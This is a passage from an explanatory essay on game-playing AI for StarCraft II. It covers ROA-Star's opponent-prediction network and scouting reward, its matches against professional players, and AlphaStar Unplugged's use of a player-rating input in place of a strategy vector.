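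DeepMind's tests against its own cannon rusher, one of the 17 fixed-strategy agents, didn't rule out these losses. A main agent could beat that agent's rush and still lose to a person who placed the cannons somewhere else.

To address this, Tencent's ROA-Star gave the agent an estimate of the opponent's plan. Before league training, Huang's team trained a separate network on human replays. One part of the network compresses only what the player can see of the opponent into a vector. A second part uses that vector to predict what the player can't see: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies it is researching, and whether its important buildings are hidden outside its base. On 3,000 replays kept out of training, the predictions reached a mean average precision of 0.73 for technologies and 0.75 for hidden buildings, where 1 is perfect.

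This vector describes what the opponent seems to be doing, and it changes with each new observation. Unlike the vector, z describes what the agent should do and stays fixed throughout a game. The network that produces the vector stays frozen in the league, while the agent learns how to use the vector.

The agent also earns a reward for scouting. Every 30 seconds, the system measures how far the prediction error has fallen, using the same logarithmic error as in imitation learning. Suppose the opponent has a Dark Shrine and the network gives this a 5% probability. The error on that item is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If a scout finds the building and the probability rises to 95%, the error falls to about 0.05, and the agent earns about 2.9. The agent isn't penalized when the error rises, because predictions get harder as the opponent keeps building.

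In 2,000 games between a main agent with both additions and one without them, the agent with them discovered new enemy buildings much sooner. Its win rate was also 30 points higher against the teleporting stalkers and 6 to 10 points higher against the other three fixed-strategy opponents.

Huang and colleagues don't state how many games these percentages cover. If it was 100 for each, as in their other comparisons, luck could explain the gain of six points but not the gain of 30, so only the stalker result is convincing. Both agents still preferred the same technology, a stargate followed by a robotics facility, so the improved agent was mostly adjusting one standard plan rather than choosing among many.

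The team also recorded the memory of the reimplemented AlphaStar's policy during games against the four opponents and projected it onto a two-dimensional map. The points for the different opponents overlapped throughout, even in the sixth minute, when ROA-Star's prediction vectors formed separate groups. This suggests that the AlphaStar agent retained little information about its opponent's strategy. But the comparison is uneven, because a policy's memory also holds the agent's own economy, army and plans, which may dominate a two-dimensional map, while the prediction network receives only information about the opponent. Training a small classifier to identify the opponent from the memory would be a better test.

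The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prediction vector from that of the scouting reward, since the team added both at once. The reward also doesn't teach the agent how to respond to what it finds, which was the weakness of AlphaStar's Terran agent against Serral. The agent has to learn that from winning and losing.

### Sixty games against three professionals

Huang and colleagues also ran ROA-Star without a z when they tested it against people. Unlike DeepMind, they wanted to know what would happen when opponents could study the agent. They invited three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, to play 20 games each on one map. Each played two sessions of ten games, a week apart, and could watch the replays in between. The researchers encouraged them to try different strategies and find weaknesses.

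| Player | World rank (Protoss) | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It also beat herO, ranked second, in one best-of-three match (2–0) and lost another (1–2). Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could consistently beat it.

ROA-Star did worse in later games against at least two of the three players. It won the first best-of-five against each player, so it had at least three wins after five games. Jieshi and MacSed each finished level with it after 20 games, so it won at most 7 of the last 15 against each of them. The researchers noticed the decline and attribute it to the players learning about the agent. Twenty games may be too few to show where the decline would have stopped.

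Payment may also have mattered a little. The players could choose either a flat 100 yuan per game or 150 for a win and 50 for a loss. Cyan chose the flat fee and was the only player to lose overall, but one player's choice is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

A conditional agent could have been worth testing against human players, who can study replays to find an opponent's habits. An agent that draws a new human strategy, z, before each game has fewer habits to find, even if it reacts less well within a game. Neither DeepMind nor Tencent published games in which people played the same agent with and without z.

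### Player rating instead of a plan in AlphaStar Unplugged

When DeepMind returned to StarCraft II in 2023, it left z out of the network. Mathieu and colleagues trained agents only on recorded human games, without a league. The agents' inputs include their resources, their upgrades and the number of each unit they own, but not a build order or cumulative statistics from a finished game.

Instead of a plan, the network received the matchmaking rating (MMR) of the player whose actions it was imitating. In test games, the team set this input to its highest value to make the agent play like the best humans in the data. The input controls the quality of play but does not specify a strategy. The team published no comparison with an agent without this input, so its effect is unknown.

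The new imitation agent was stronger than DeepMind's old supervised one. It beat the built-in "very hard" opponent in 88% of games, while the old design, retrained to play all three races with one network, won 75%. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better tuning, but the result at least shows that an imitation agent can do well without z. z was also less necessary here because it was meant to stop reinforcement learning from abandoning human strategies, and the successful methods in this project stayed close to human play anyway.

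None of this tested how well the policy reacts to an opponent. The team found that a network without any memory beat the same built-in opponent more often (84%) than one with an LSTM like AlphaStar's (70%). A network without memory still gets the last known state of enemy buildings as input, but it forgets an enemy army that has moved out of view. If forgetting the army doesn't hurt its results against the built-in opponent, then a high win rate against that opponent doesn't require much scouting.

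The project also provides a rare published case of an input that made no noticeable difference to a StarCraft agent. The team trained the agent with the result of each recorded game, a win or a loss, as an input, and in test games always set that input to a win. Mathieu and colleagues cite two known weaknesses of the technique: a result depends partly on an unpredictable opponent, and the agent can't combine the good parts of different games.

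Knowing who won a game may barely help a network predict a player's decisions. Matchmaking gives both players about an even chance of winning, so winners and losers make most decisions similarly. Suppose that after the cybernetics core, 21% of eventual winners and 19% of eventual losers build a stargate next. Knowing the result would reduce the network's average error on this choice from 0.5004 to 0.5001. In the earlier invented example, where z shows whether a stargate comes next, the error falls from 0.50 to 0.04, which is more than a thousand times the reduction. Imitation learning therefore trains a network to rely far more on z than on the result.
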